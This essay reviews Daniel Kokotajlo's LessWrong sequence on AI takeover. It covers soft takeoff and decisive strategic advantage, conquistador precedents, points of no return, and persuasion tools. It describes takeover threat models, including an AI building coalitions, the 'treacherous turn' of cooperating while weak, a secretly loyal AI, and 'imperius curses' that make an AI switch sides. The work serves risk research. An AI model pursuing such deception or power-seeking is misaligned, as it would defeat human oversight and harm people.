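# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future"

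## What is the sequence, and what view of AI takeover does it dispute?

*Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future* is a sequence of eight posts by Daniel Kokotajlo on how artificial intelligence might come to control the world. Many of the posts use historical cases as precedents. Kokotajlo published the sequence between August 2019 and August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have a long-standing interest in AI risk. A former OpenAI researcher, he founded and directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast of how AI might take over by 2030.

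Kokotajlo suggests reading the posts in this order, though he admits he has no evidence that it is the best one:

1. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020), on when it becomes too late to prevent a takeover.
2. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (February 2020), on small European forces that subdued much larger societies.
3. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (a talk of June 2020), on the same cases.
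4. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (August 2019), on whether one project could pull far ahead during a gradual transition.
5. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), in which Kokotajlo retracts the main argument of the August 2019 post.
6. *Persuasion Tools: AI takeover without AGI or agency?* (November 2020), on AI that changes what people believe. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do.
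7. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), on whether economic growth would give warning.
8. *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), a year-by-year forecast.

Kokotajlo recommends *The date of AI Takeover* and *Against GDP as a metric* to readers who have time for only two posts, and adds the post on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso for those who have time for three.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having vastly superhuman capability. A soft takeoff, or slow takeoff, is gradual and shared among many projects. Kokotajlo describes it as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a comparison he heard from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend). An unaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want.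 An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain effective control of the world against human wishes, whether by force, politics or persuasion.

The term "decisive strategic advantage", or DSA, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An actor has a DSA when its lead is large enough that it could achieve complete world domination. An actor with a DSA may still not take over the world, because it could be too cautious or too ethical to try, or could try and fail. The point of no return, or PONR, is the time at which people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so.

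### More power than the rest of the world combined

Early writing on AI takeover, above all by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagined one project building one AI that would improve itself too quickly for anyone else to respond. Kokotajlo's opponents find this unrealistic. They argue that an actor bent on world domination must overcome everyone who would resist, so it needs more power than the rest of the world combined. It must either start out very large, like the United States or China, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. A small project could grow that fast only if an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI, happened mostly within that project. But sudden jumps in technology are rare, and in a gradual takeoff other projects would have systems only slightly worse than the leader's and could band together against it.

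Kokotajlo attributes versions of this view to Christiano and to Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects the gradual case because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will have a slightly worse AGI before anybody has a real one. That weaker system would already transform the world, and whoever then built the stronger one would face rivals with economies and armies almost as advanced as their own.

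It looks hard for a small project to outcompete the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion that Grace ran on Bostrom's book, participants debated the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to do so. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's. He allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, but he thought such a shock unlikely.

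Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) presents a more recent, related view. In it, Tom Davidson argues that the leading country in AI could reach a DSA through economic growth alone if it first held more than half of world output. If it held less than half, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks the United States might well exceed half, given that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But it would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, which he expects to take a large and well-coordinated effort. On this view, a great power or bloc could still dominate the world, but there is little reason to fear that a company or a single AI would.

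Kokotajlo challenges two parts of the position. In the conquistador posts, he disputes how much power a takeover requires. In the soft-takeoff post, he sets that question aside, accepts that takeoff will be gradual, and argues that one project could still get far enough ahead to take over.

### The soft-takeoff argument

Kokotajlo thinks there is at least a 30% chance that a single AI project or a single AI will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), even if the future is like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He is not mainly worried about a human group conquering the world. An unaligned AI inside the leading project might do it, while a project with an aligned AI might hold back and use its position to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

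The argument starts from military history. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have taken over the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight, planes could shoot down those built 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. To compare the war-making ability of states, Kokotajlo borrows the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 stood some 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He adds that he is not a historian, and the ratings are not based on a calculation.

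One commenter objected that an army cannot fight without the economy behind it, and that Germany in 1910 would have lost the trade it depended on. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or else reorganised that economy within a year or two. The commenter replied that the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel or steel of the right quality, so the German tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. The same commenter pointed out that the United States suffered a political defeat in Afghanistan, even though the country's serious weapons mostly dated from a war that had ended in 1989. Kokotajlo accepted the example but was unsure what to conclude from it about AI. It seems to count against his view, because a decisive strategic advantage requires control of the world, and superior weapons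 did not give the United States lasting control of Afghanistan.

But if a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era, Kokotajlo reasons, a 3-year lead should be enough when change is 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times faster. This leaves open how one project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo answers with a toy model. Many projects produce innovations, and each project decides whether to publish an innovation for everyone to use or keep it for itself. For example, a world might have 1,000 public innovations, a leading project with 100 private ones, and 20 rivals with 50 private ones each. The rivals together hold ten times as many private innovations as the leader, but each rival can use only 1,050 innovations, while the leader can use 1,100. If access to more innovations also makes a project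 faster at finding new ones, the leader's margin grows.

The model works only if the leader can keep its secrets, and Kokotajlo takes up three ways in which it might fail to.

Research may go 10 to 100 times faster, but Kokotajlo expects leaking and spying to increase only a little because they still depend on people in ordinary institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo attributes this to an entire economy being much leakier than one AI project and having decades to leak.

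A project that hoards its inventions gives up the income from selling them. Kokotajlo points out that AI companies go for years without a profit; DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Christiano replied that firms sell access to their technology because the revenue pays for more technology, so a project that refuses to sell ends up with less of it than its competitors. In an economy growing very fast, even a rich backer would soon be poor compared with the firms that had sold and reinvested. Kokotajlo came to see this as a strong objection, and suggested that a government could overcome it by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project. Another commenter proposed that a company could sell a service and keep the method secret, as Google does with search. That is harder with AI models because, as Forethought notes, customers can train their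 own models on the outputs of the one they pay for.

Rivals might form a coalition and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. He also says that a successful coalition would count as one more project, which could then gain a DSA itself. He concedes quite a lot here if the coalition is broad. He insists that a few people would control even a broad coalition, but Christiano expected one to look much like the present world economy.

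Kokotajlo's sketch of such a takeoff contains an arithmetic slip that matters. The leading companies "go quiet", the front-runner's one-year lead narrows to six months, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speedup he assumes, 10 to 100 times, the correct range is 5 to 50 years. Six months would therefore match a 30-year lead only if change ran at least 60 times faster, slightly above the middle of his assumed range.

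### The retraction

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably confer a DSA in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this size are reasonably common. But he had made a mistake in reasoning about whether the leader could keep its lead for several years. He had weighed spies and lost sales against the benefits of being in front, such as exclusive use of one's own ideas, easier recruitment and the power to lobby for rules that slow competitors, and had judged that the lead was more likely to grow than shrink. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Many commenters had attacked this part of the argument, but as far as he could tell none had noticed the error.

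The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Kokotajlo. In this example, a leader is 300 ideas ahead of its rival. Its lead in time is the number of years the rival needs to reach the leader's present position, which is 300 divided by the number of ideas the rival gains each year.

| | Rival gains 100 ideas a year | Rival gains 1,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in ideas | 300 | 300 |
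| Lead in time | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| Lead needed for a DSA | 30 years | 3 years |
| Ideas needed for a DSA | 3,000 | 3,000 |

When progress speeds up tenfold, the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) falls from 30 years to 3, but the leader's actual lead also falls, from 3 years to 0.3. Its lead is still only a tenth of what it needs, and to reach a DSA it must widen the gap from 300 ideas to 3,000. Kokotajlo compares this to turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

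Whether a project could do this depends on where its ideas come from. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader and its rival are like two identical cars joining a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. In the example, a leader that stayed 3 years ahead throughout the speed-up would reach 3,000 ideas and have its DSA. If the leader instead discovers only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public research, most of the acceleration comes from research that helps both projects equally. Its lead then grows slightly in ideas but shrinks dramatically in time.

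One commenter asked whether gaining a DSA depends on a lead in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", called his model "a bit janky", and said he would like to see data on whether the years needed for a DSA had fallen in proportion to the rise in the rate of new ideas. Going by the bottom row of the table, measuring the lead in ideas does not seem to save the original argument by itself. If the required time shrinks in exact proportion to the speed of progress, the requirement is always 3,000 ideas. The objection would help the leader only if that proportion did not hold, for instance if a few hundred late ideas about AI were worth thousands of earlier ones in a war.

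A reviewer on LessWrong thought Kokotajlo was too hard on himself, because the title's claim that soft takeoff *can* still lead to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) still held. Kokotajlo agreed about the title but said the core argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that a DSA becomes less likely the more widely projects share in a takeoff. He made one large exception, for a single corporation that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, which he thought would probably be enough for a DSA.

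Kokotajlo also found that he and Christiano disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano had agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo was picturing a company, usually one already controlled by AIs it had built or bought, taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war. If a takeover can happen that way, a DSA is a poor thing to watch for, and he wrote that he had shifted his attention from DSAs to PONRs.

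Kokotajlo returned to the argument about leads in August 2025, when he debated Davidson in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He again argued that technology leaks at human speed, and estimated that a six-month lead at 100 times normal speed would be worth about 50 years in military terms. Davidson replied that if both sides have advanced AI, copying should speed up as much as inventing does. Kokotajlo agreed for cases where the two sides' AIs are about equally good, but he had in mind a country deep in an intelligence explosion with everyone else months behind. That version avoids the 2019 error to the extent that the leader's own AIs generate most of its progress, because public research (the wind in the car analogy) would then contribute little.

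The value of a few months' lead therefore depends on the speed of takeoff. Kokotajlo noted that in the *AI 2027* scenario, once AI has made algorithmic progress 100 times faster, a project six months behind still has no AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that a country relying on the weaker AI might then copy too slowly to keep up. But he thought it could still catch up if the intelligence explosion fizzled out while physical industry still had many years of growth ahead.

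## Do the conquistadors show that a small force can take over?

In the early sixteenth century, a few Spanish and Portuguese expeditions subdued societies far larger than themselves. Kokotajlo offers three of these campaigns as counterexamples to the claim that a takeover requires more power than the rest of the world combined. When he published the post in February 2020, he had read only Wikipedia articles on the subject. He warned that historical cases may be suggestive but don't prove anything about AI.

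### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On his way to the capital, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor admitted him to the city, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. Then a Spanish force twice the size of his landed to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. He left 200 men in the capital, defeated the newcomers and took the survivors into his army. While he was away, the Spaniards in the capital massacred some nobles at a festival, and the city began to revolt. Cortés rejoined his men just before the rebels besieged them in the palace, and in the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. They took refuge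 in Tlaxcala, a city-state hostile to the Aztecs, and launched a general uprising from there. The final assault on Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, and the last emperor surrendered on 13 August.

Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic and a civil war had weakened it. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in that war. He agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed his retinue, seized him, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. With the help of some Inca generals, Pizarro took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

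Afonso de Albuquerque commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, which then carried most of the world's trade. In 1506 he helped his king plan to seize strategic ports there and shut other traders out. Kokotajlo says he had carried out the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He depended on local allies against enemies who had larger armies and sometimes more cannons. No epidemic or civil war helped him, but he was only trying to hold ports, whereas Cortés and Pizarro were trying to conquer whole empires.

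### Kokotajlo's explanation

Technology is part of the explanation. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, and the Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and cannons than their rivals. Kokotajlo doubts that this was enough. He asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the other factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztec and Inca rulers had no comparable experience and did not foresee that the Spaniards would kidnap them.

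According to HistoryNet, experience also misled Cortés, who drew the wrong lesson from his victory over a Maya army made up mostly of conscripted commoners. When he first met trained Tlaxcaltec soldiers, a small party of them killed two of his horses and wounded two men and three more horses. The Tlaxcaltecs later became his most important allies, so his success seems to have depended at least as much on learning quickly as on what he knew when he landed.

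Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the resources, only moderately better technology and skill, little knowledge of the region, and infighting. An AI might therefore be able to take over without superweapons such as self-replicating nanobots. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberwarfare, intelligence analysis and propaganda might be enough. The AI might also only need to be somewhat better than the other AIs around it, most of which humans would still control.

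### How a small force grows

In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The would-be ruler must be a better Schelling point than any rival, meaning an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The would-be ruler must also beat rivals in battle, but can fight them one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, and some rivals change sides without fighting.

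A commenter on the talk compared this to how people become very rich. The richest people have enough of an edge to keep control of an enterprise that can grow to the size of the world economy, without being a million times more able than the average person. Similarly, once a conqueror's edge passes some threshold, the size of the conquest may depend mainly on how much there is to conquer. The threshold is like that of an epidemic, in that the coalition keeps growing only if each group that joins brings in more than one further group on average. Kokotajlo agreed and gave up his idea of a fixed multiplier between an army's strength on paper and its strength in practice.

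Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault on Tenochtitlan fit this model. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, facing between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of their own side. Depending on the estimates, the attacking army was between about a quarter and two and a half times the size of the defending one. It was 160 to 400 times as large as the force of 500 that Cortés had two years earlier.

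Counting allies, the army that took Tenochtitlan was not small. The case supports the claim that a very small group can come to lead a coalition about as strong as its enemy. It gives little support to the broader claim that a weak side can beat a much stronger one. Even the narrower claim is a problem for Kokotajlo's opponents, because they assume that an actor must own overwhelming power or build it alone to take over. But the outcome then depends on why the allies joined and whether they could have left.

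### Disease

Matthew Barnett, who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, argued in an exchange with Kokotajlo that Old World diseases were the main cause of the American conquests. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles or influenza. By some estimates, such diseases eventually killed 90% to 95% of them. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people did have immunity, until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine to protect themselves from malaria. In his view, even a technologically primitive group could have taken over if it had been immune to a disease that was killing everyone else.

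Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that it could not account for the scale of the American conquests. If a small force with a moderate edge defeats a society 10,000 times its size after disease has removed 90% of that society's strength, it has still defeated the equivalent of a society 1,000 times its size. He thought that if disease had kept Europeans out of Africa, this helped his case, because otherwise Africa would be a place where better technology and skill had failed.

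Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Another commenter put the implied loss at 99.9% or more, which would shrink the 10,000-fold disparity to about tenfold. Kokotajlo said elsewhere that he would have expected the conquistadors' equipment alone to let them beat a force about ten times their size. If Barnett is right about the collapse, diplomatic skill is hardly needed to explain the conquest.

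But the 90% figure covers many decades of repeated epidemics. Kokotajlo thought that closer to half had died by the time of the conquests, and Barnett himself later cited 40% for the Aztecs. Losing half the population would only reduce a 10,000-fold disparity to 5,000-fold. The dispute is therefore more about how badly the deaths disrupted command and loyalty than about how many people died. That disruption differed between the two American cases.

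Kokotajlo found in Charles Mann's book *1493* that smallpox struck Mexico only after Cortés had fled the capital. The disease therefore cannot explain how Cortés got into the city, captured the emperor or won his first allies. Kokotajlo also notes that it killed Cortés's native allies as well as his enemies. But Cortés was driven out after those early successes and won the siege only after the epidemic, so the timing does not show that he could have won without it. Mann gives disease a larger role in the victory than Kokotajlo does.

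In Peru, the epidemic came before Pizarro. Barnett quotes the geographer Jared Diamond, who says that smallpox killed the previous emperor and most of his court around 1526, then killed his heir, and so caused the civil war that was underway when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common, and that a society in one would have been just as vulnerable without a plague. His reply is plausible, but it means that the conquest depended on unusual disorder, whatever the cause.

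Kokotajlo accepted this for a time. He added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to the post, but later withdrew it, saying that he had since read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct. The first book was a nineteenth-century narrative of both conquests, which is a weak basis for judging the role of disease if, as Barnett says, historians only began to take that role seriously in the 1960s. The caveat seems right for Peru and at least possible for Mexico. Afonso is the only clear case of a small force succeeding without such chaos and disruption, and he did not conquer an empire.

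### Allies and control

Research on the native allies supports Kokotajlo's model of conquest better than it supports his headline claim. Writing for Oxford University Press (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls it a "blatant falsehood" that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire, because tens of thousands of Mesoamericans served as warriors, guides and translators. The historian Matthew Restall goes further, arguing that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives pursuing their own political aims, according to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

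Kokotajlo himself said that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, but he was puzzled that no local ruler had exploited the quarrels among the Spaniards and prevailed. Restall's account for Oxford University Press suggests that some came close. When Tenochtitlan surrendered, the city-states of Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were poised to dominate the region, and the thousand Spaniards present were very far from controlling Mexico. They and their more numerous native allies fought on for another 26 years. In 1521, a Tlaxcaltec leader could reasonably have believed that the Spaniards had helped Tlaxcala to win.

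Commenters on the talk disagreed about how much such a conquest is worth. One expected newly conquered land to cost more to hold than it yielded. Others replied that the Spaniards kept local elites in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The Spaniards were able to profit and, in the long run, dominate without complete control. Within a generation, Spain was drawing enough wealth from the Americas to cause inflation in Europe, even though the last native rebellion in Mexico did not end until 1933.

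The same commenters asked why nobody has ever conquered the whole world, if each conquest makes the next one easier. One had found that large premodern empires seemed to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million and split within a generation. Kokotajlo suggested that communication gets harder as an empire grows, and that its members feel less need to stick together once their enemies are weak and far away. Both effects would limit how large an empire could grow, although an AI that can copy itself and communicate instantly might be less affected than the Mongols were.

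Jason Sharman, a scholar of international relations, disputes that superior armies explain European expansion. In *Myths of military revolution* he argues that the changes that transformed warfare inside Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. This matches Kokotajlo's view that the conquerors lacked overwhelming force. But according to StrategyPage's review of his book on the subject, Sharman also holds that Europeans of this period built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they held mostly small coastal footholds and quite often suffered serious defeats.

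The reviewer adds that Sharman does not properly explain the British success in India, which may be a better precedent for Kokotajlo than any of his three. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive persuaded an enemy general to change sides, and his force from the East India Company, a private corporation, defeated a much larger Bengali army. The victory, which did not depend on an epidemic, gave the company its first major territory. Barnett objected that the British came to India centuries later, with a large technological lead and vast fleets. Kokotajlo answered that the fleets resulted from successful colonisation, and guessed that the technological gap was smaller at Plassey than in Mexico.

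### A larger technological gap

One listener at the talk suggested that steel armour amounted to a god-like power because Aztec weapons could not get through it. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Many Spaniards died in battle, and the whole expedition was nearly destroyed several times. After reading further, he ranked horses above armour and found that a small fleet built on the lake around Tenochtitlan had been extremely important, and perhaps necessary, for the siege.

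A commenter on Kokotajlo's post quoted a harder objection from a professional military historian. The historian puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies. Horses, ocean-going ships or disciplined formations alone would have given almost any of those societies an overwhelming advantage. A Roman legion that crossed the Atlantic would have had many of the same strengths. Kokotajlo saw no strong conflict with his own view, since he agreed that technology was the main factor. But "thousands of years behind" is hard to reconcile with his claim that the Spaniards' technology was "better but not that much better". If the historian is right, the American cases show that a small group can take over when it has a very large technological lead, and few of Kokotajlo's opponents would deny that.

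Another commenter credited Portuguese success in the Indian Ocean to the lateen sail, a triangular sail that let Portuguese ships tack into the wind while the seasonal monsoon kept local fleets at one end of the ocean for half the year. This seems wrong, because according to a history that Far Outliers (2025) excerpts, the dhows of the western Indian Ocean also traditionally carried lateen sails, and some were larger than the ships of Vasco da Gama, who led the first Portuguese voyage to India. But dhow builders traditionally stitched the hulls with coconut-fibre rope instead of nailing them. This fits better with the military historian's explanation that differences in shipbuilding made Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the region. Afonso was therefore ahead in the technology his plan most depended on.

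### Luck, failures and Japan

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar story from the same period, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. Three such successes from one part of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be chance. But because he was looking for successful conquerors, his search gives little evidence about how often such attempts fail.

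When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that six to a dozen other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He did not count them against his argument, because they never faced an empire like those of the Aztecs or Incas. That is fair for the Americas, but the European defeats in Africa and Asia that Sharman describes do count against it. Without a tally of those defeats, the three cases show only that such conquests are possible.

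Kokotajlo himself raises the case of Japan, which kept its independence after an American fleet under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to force it to trade. He suggests that Japan lacked the experience gap that had doomed the Aztecs and Incas. Its government followed foreign affairs through Dutch and Chinese visitors, and the Dutch had told it that Perry was coming. Its ruler also stayed away from Perry. Kokotajlo does not rely much on this explanation and thinks Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more.

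He was wrong to say that Japan modernised without a change of regime. As the OER Project explains, Japan's leaders began to demand reform after seeing what European states were doing to China, but the changes added to unrest at home and a brief civil war followed. The shogun's government fell in 1868. Japan is still useful evidence that a society with warning, and some years to act on it, can hold off a stronger power, but it is a weaker test than it looks because Perry wanted trade, not conquest.

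### From conquistadors to AI

The political parts of the analogy carry over best. Companies and governments are rivals, as the Mesoamerican city-states were, and some might accept an AI's help to beat the others. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers end up in charge. He also sees Cortés and Pizarro as a precedent for the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. Pizarro, for example, got close to Atahualpa by promising that he came in peace.

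State backing is harder to apply to AI. All three commanders gained from claiming to represent a powerful kingdom that would soon send more men, though the men sent after Cortés came to arrest him. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could make a similar claim by telling people that every later AI will give the same advice, so they must accept it or do without AI. But the kingdoms did send reinforcements, and their ships, horses and steel came from places that no Aztec army could reach. An AI would at first depend on data centres and power stations in its opponents' territory.

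The Aztecs and Incas also had little or no warning, whereas people build AI systems, can test them before release, and have argued about AI takeover for years. But Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico, while an AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about its opponents from the start. Nobody could have punished Cortés on the Aztecs' behalf, but a commenter on another copy of Kokotajlo's post suggested that small organisations do not take over weak countries today because a leading nation might punish them.

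In a December 2021 review of the post, Kokotajlo said he thought estimates like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's relied on a flawed model of conquest. In a report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith had given such an AI only a 40% chance of taking over the world even if it had escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. The three cases are a good reason to drop the assumption that an AI would need god-like powers to take over. They don't help much in estimating the probability, because the failed conquests are uncounted and the victories in the Americas came with disease, a wide technological gap or both.

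More recent work applies similar reasoning to people who seize power with the help of AI. In a 2025 scenario set in the world of *AI 2027*, the head of an AI company uses a secretly loyal AI to take over through persuasion and politics. One critic replied that there is research on AI nudging large groups of people, but no evidence that AI could get particular individuals to do particular things. Cortés and Pizarro relied on that kind of influence, since they won by making deals with individual rulers and generals.

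## When would it be too late to prevent a takeover?

If an AI gained power as Cortés did, by adding allies one at a time, its opponents might lose their chance to stop it long before it ruled anything. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that people worried about AI should try to predict this earlier moment, the point of no return (PONR). It could come years before any AI holds political power, and even before economic growth speeds up.

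The idea came out of conversations about careers. Someone who expects an AI takeover soon has little reason to start a plan that takes many years to have an effect. Kokotajlo thinks the deadline for such plans is the point of no return (PONR), not the takeover itself. Suppose, with invented dates, that an AI takes over in 2040 and the PONR comes in 2033. A researcher who begins ten years of training in 2025 will finish in 2035, before the takeover but two years too late to affect it.

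Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same insight. Ord was discussing existential catastrophes in general, including climate change, whose effects arrive long after their causes. He said people should focus on the time when they can still act. The comparison with climate change is limited because scientists can estimate how much warming past emissions will cause, whereas the delay between the point of no return and an AI takeover would depend on what governments, companies and AIs did in the meantime.

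### Three ways to run out of time

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a project keeps its superhuman AGI confined because nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own unaligned AGI, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned AGI could oppose theirs. The released AGI may need years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to prevent a takeover. The example assumes that no government could stop the rivals in time and that people with weaker AIs could not resist the released AGI. The second assumption is doubtful in a gradual takeoff, unless the weaker AIs are unaligned too.

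In another example, no single AI is very powerful. Many narrow systems spread through the economy and start a slow takeoff, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for aligning them. The systems make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or to keep AIs out of positions of power. People concerned about the risk wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

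The last example involves persuasion tools, Kokotajlo's term for technologies that make it easier to change what people believe or do. In this scenario, AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but public debate has become so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take AI risk seriously. The community of people trying to reduce that risk might also break up, or get worse at seeking the truth.

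One commenter doubted that politics would matter, since an AI could skip it and build self-replicating machines. The reply was that this depends on the speed of takeoff. Political change can happen within weeks or months, so an AI that needed months or years to surpass human ability might first use political power to get resources and security. If takeoff took only days, the point of no return and the takeover would happen at almost the same time, and the distinction would matter little for planning.

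Kokotajlo later added that events other than AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, could also cause a point of no return (PONR) by ending people's ability to reduce AI risk. He thinks forecasts of AI progress should concern only the PONRs that AI causes, while someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider all of them.

### Whose influence, and how much of it?

Kokotajlo defines the PONR by the influence of "we AI risk reducers", which is roughly the community he was writing for. That community could lose its influence while others kept theirs. For example, if a government seized the leading AI projects and ignored everyone on LessWrong, the community would have passed its PONR, but the government might still prevent a takeover. The definition suits a member of the community who is choosing a career, but it is a poor guide to when humanity as a whole runs out of time,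 because it could give a date that is years too early.

The post is also inconsistent about how much influence people must lose before the PONR has passed. At the start, the PONR is the day they can no longer reduce AI risk significantly. In the conclusion, it is the day they can no longer change the direction of events, and also the day they have significantly less influence than they used to. Suppose the community could have cut the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points in 2020 but could cut it by only 4 points in 2030. The PONR would have passed by the last definition, because the community has significantly less influence than before, but not by the first, because 4 points is still a significant reduction. Taken literally, the first definition would even cover a world where somebody had solved alignment, because there would be little risk left to reduce.

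Kokotajlo accepts that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. If so, a single date for when it becomes too late can mislead people who plan around it. Someone comparing a three-year plan with a ten-year plan needs to know how much influence will be left when each one produces results. If influence halves between those dates but the longer plan makes the person ten times as effective, the longer plan is still five times better.

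Recognising a point of no return would be hard in all three examples. Outsiders might not know that a company had a superhuman AGI in confinement. Where AI is too profitable to restrain, campaigners could always hope that the next election or accident would weaken their opponents. Persuasion tools are the worst case, because they damage the judgement people need to notice the problem. Even in hindsight, people might be unable to identify the point of no return, since they would have to know whether some policy that nobody tried would have worked.

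The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. People who keep working after the PONR waste their effort, but those who wrongly decide it has passed may give up and help bring it about. The concept therefore seems more useful as a rough deadline for planning than as an event to watch for. Kokotajlo used it that way in *What 2026 looks like*, his August 2021 forecast in story form. In its entry for 2023, almost half of the AI risk community expects "some sort of point-of-no-return" by 2030.

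### Persuasion tools

Kokotajlo wrote *Persuasion Tools* at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, and labelled it as speculation. It describes six kinds of tool:

- Analyzers, which use data about an audience to design propaganda.
- Feeders, the algorithms that choose what news and search results people see.
- Chatbots that companies or governments have trained to change users' opinions.
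- Coaches, which study a person and advise someone else on how to persuade them.
- Drugs that make people more suggestible.
- "Imperius curses", inputs that make an AI agree to a request or change sides. An attacker could find them by stealing a copy of the AI and experimenting on it.

Kokotajlo expects most of these persuasion tools to improve before anyone builds AGI, because persuasion does not require general intelligence and several of the tools already exist in weak form. Advances in language models produce better chatbots and make it easier to measure traits such as a user's ideology, which developers can then train a system to change. An AI could learn from millions of conversations, far more than a human persuader could, and find strategies that work only on particular kinds of people. It would also get results much faster than past propagandists did.

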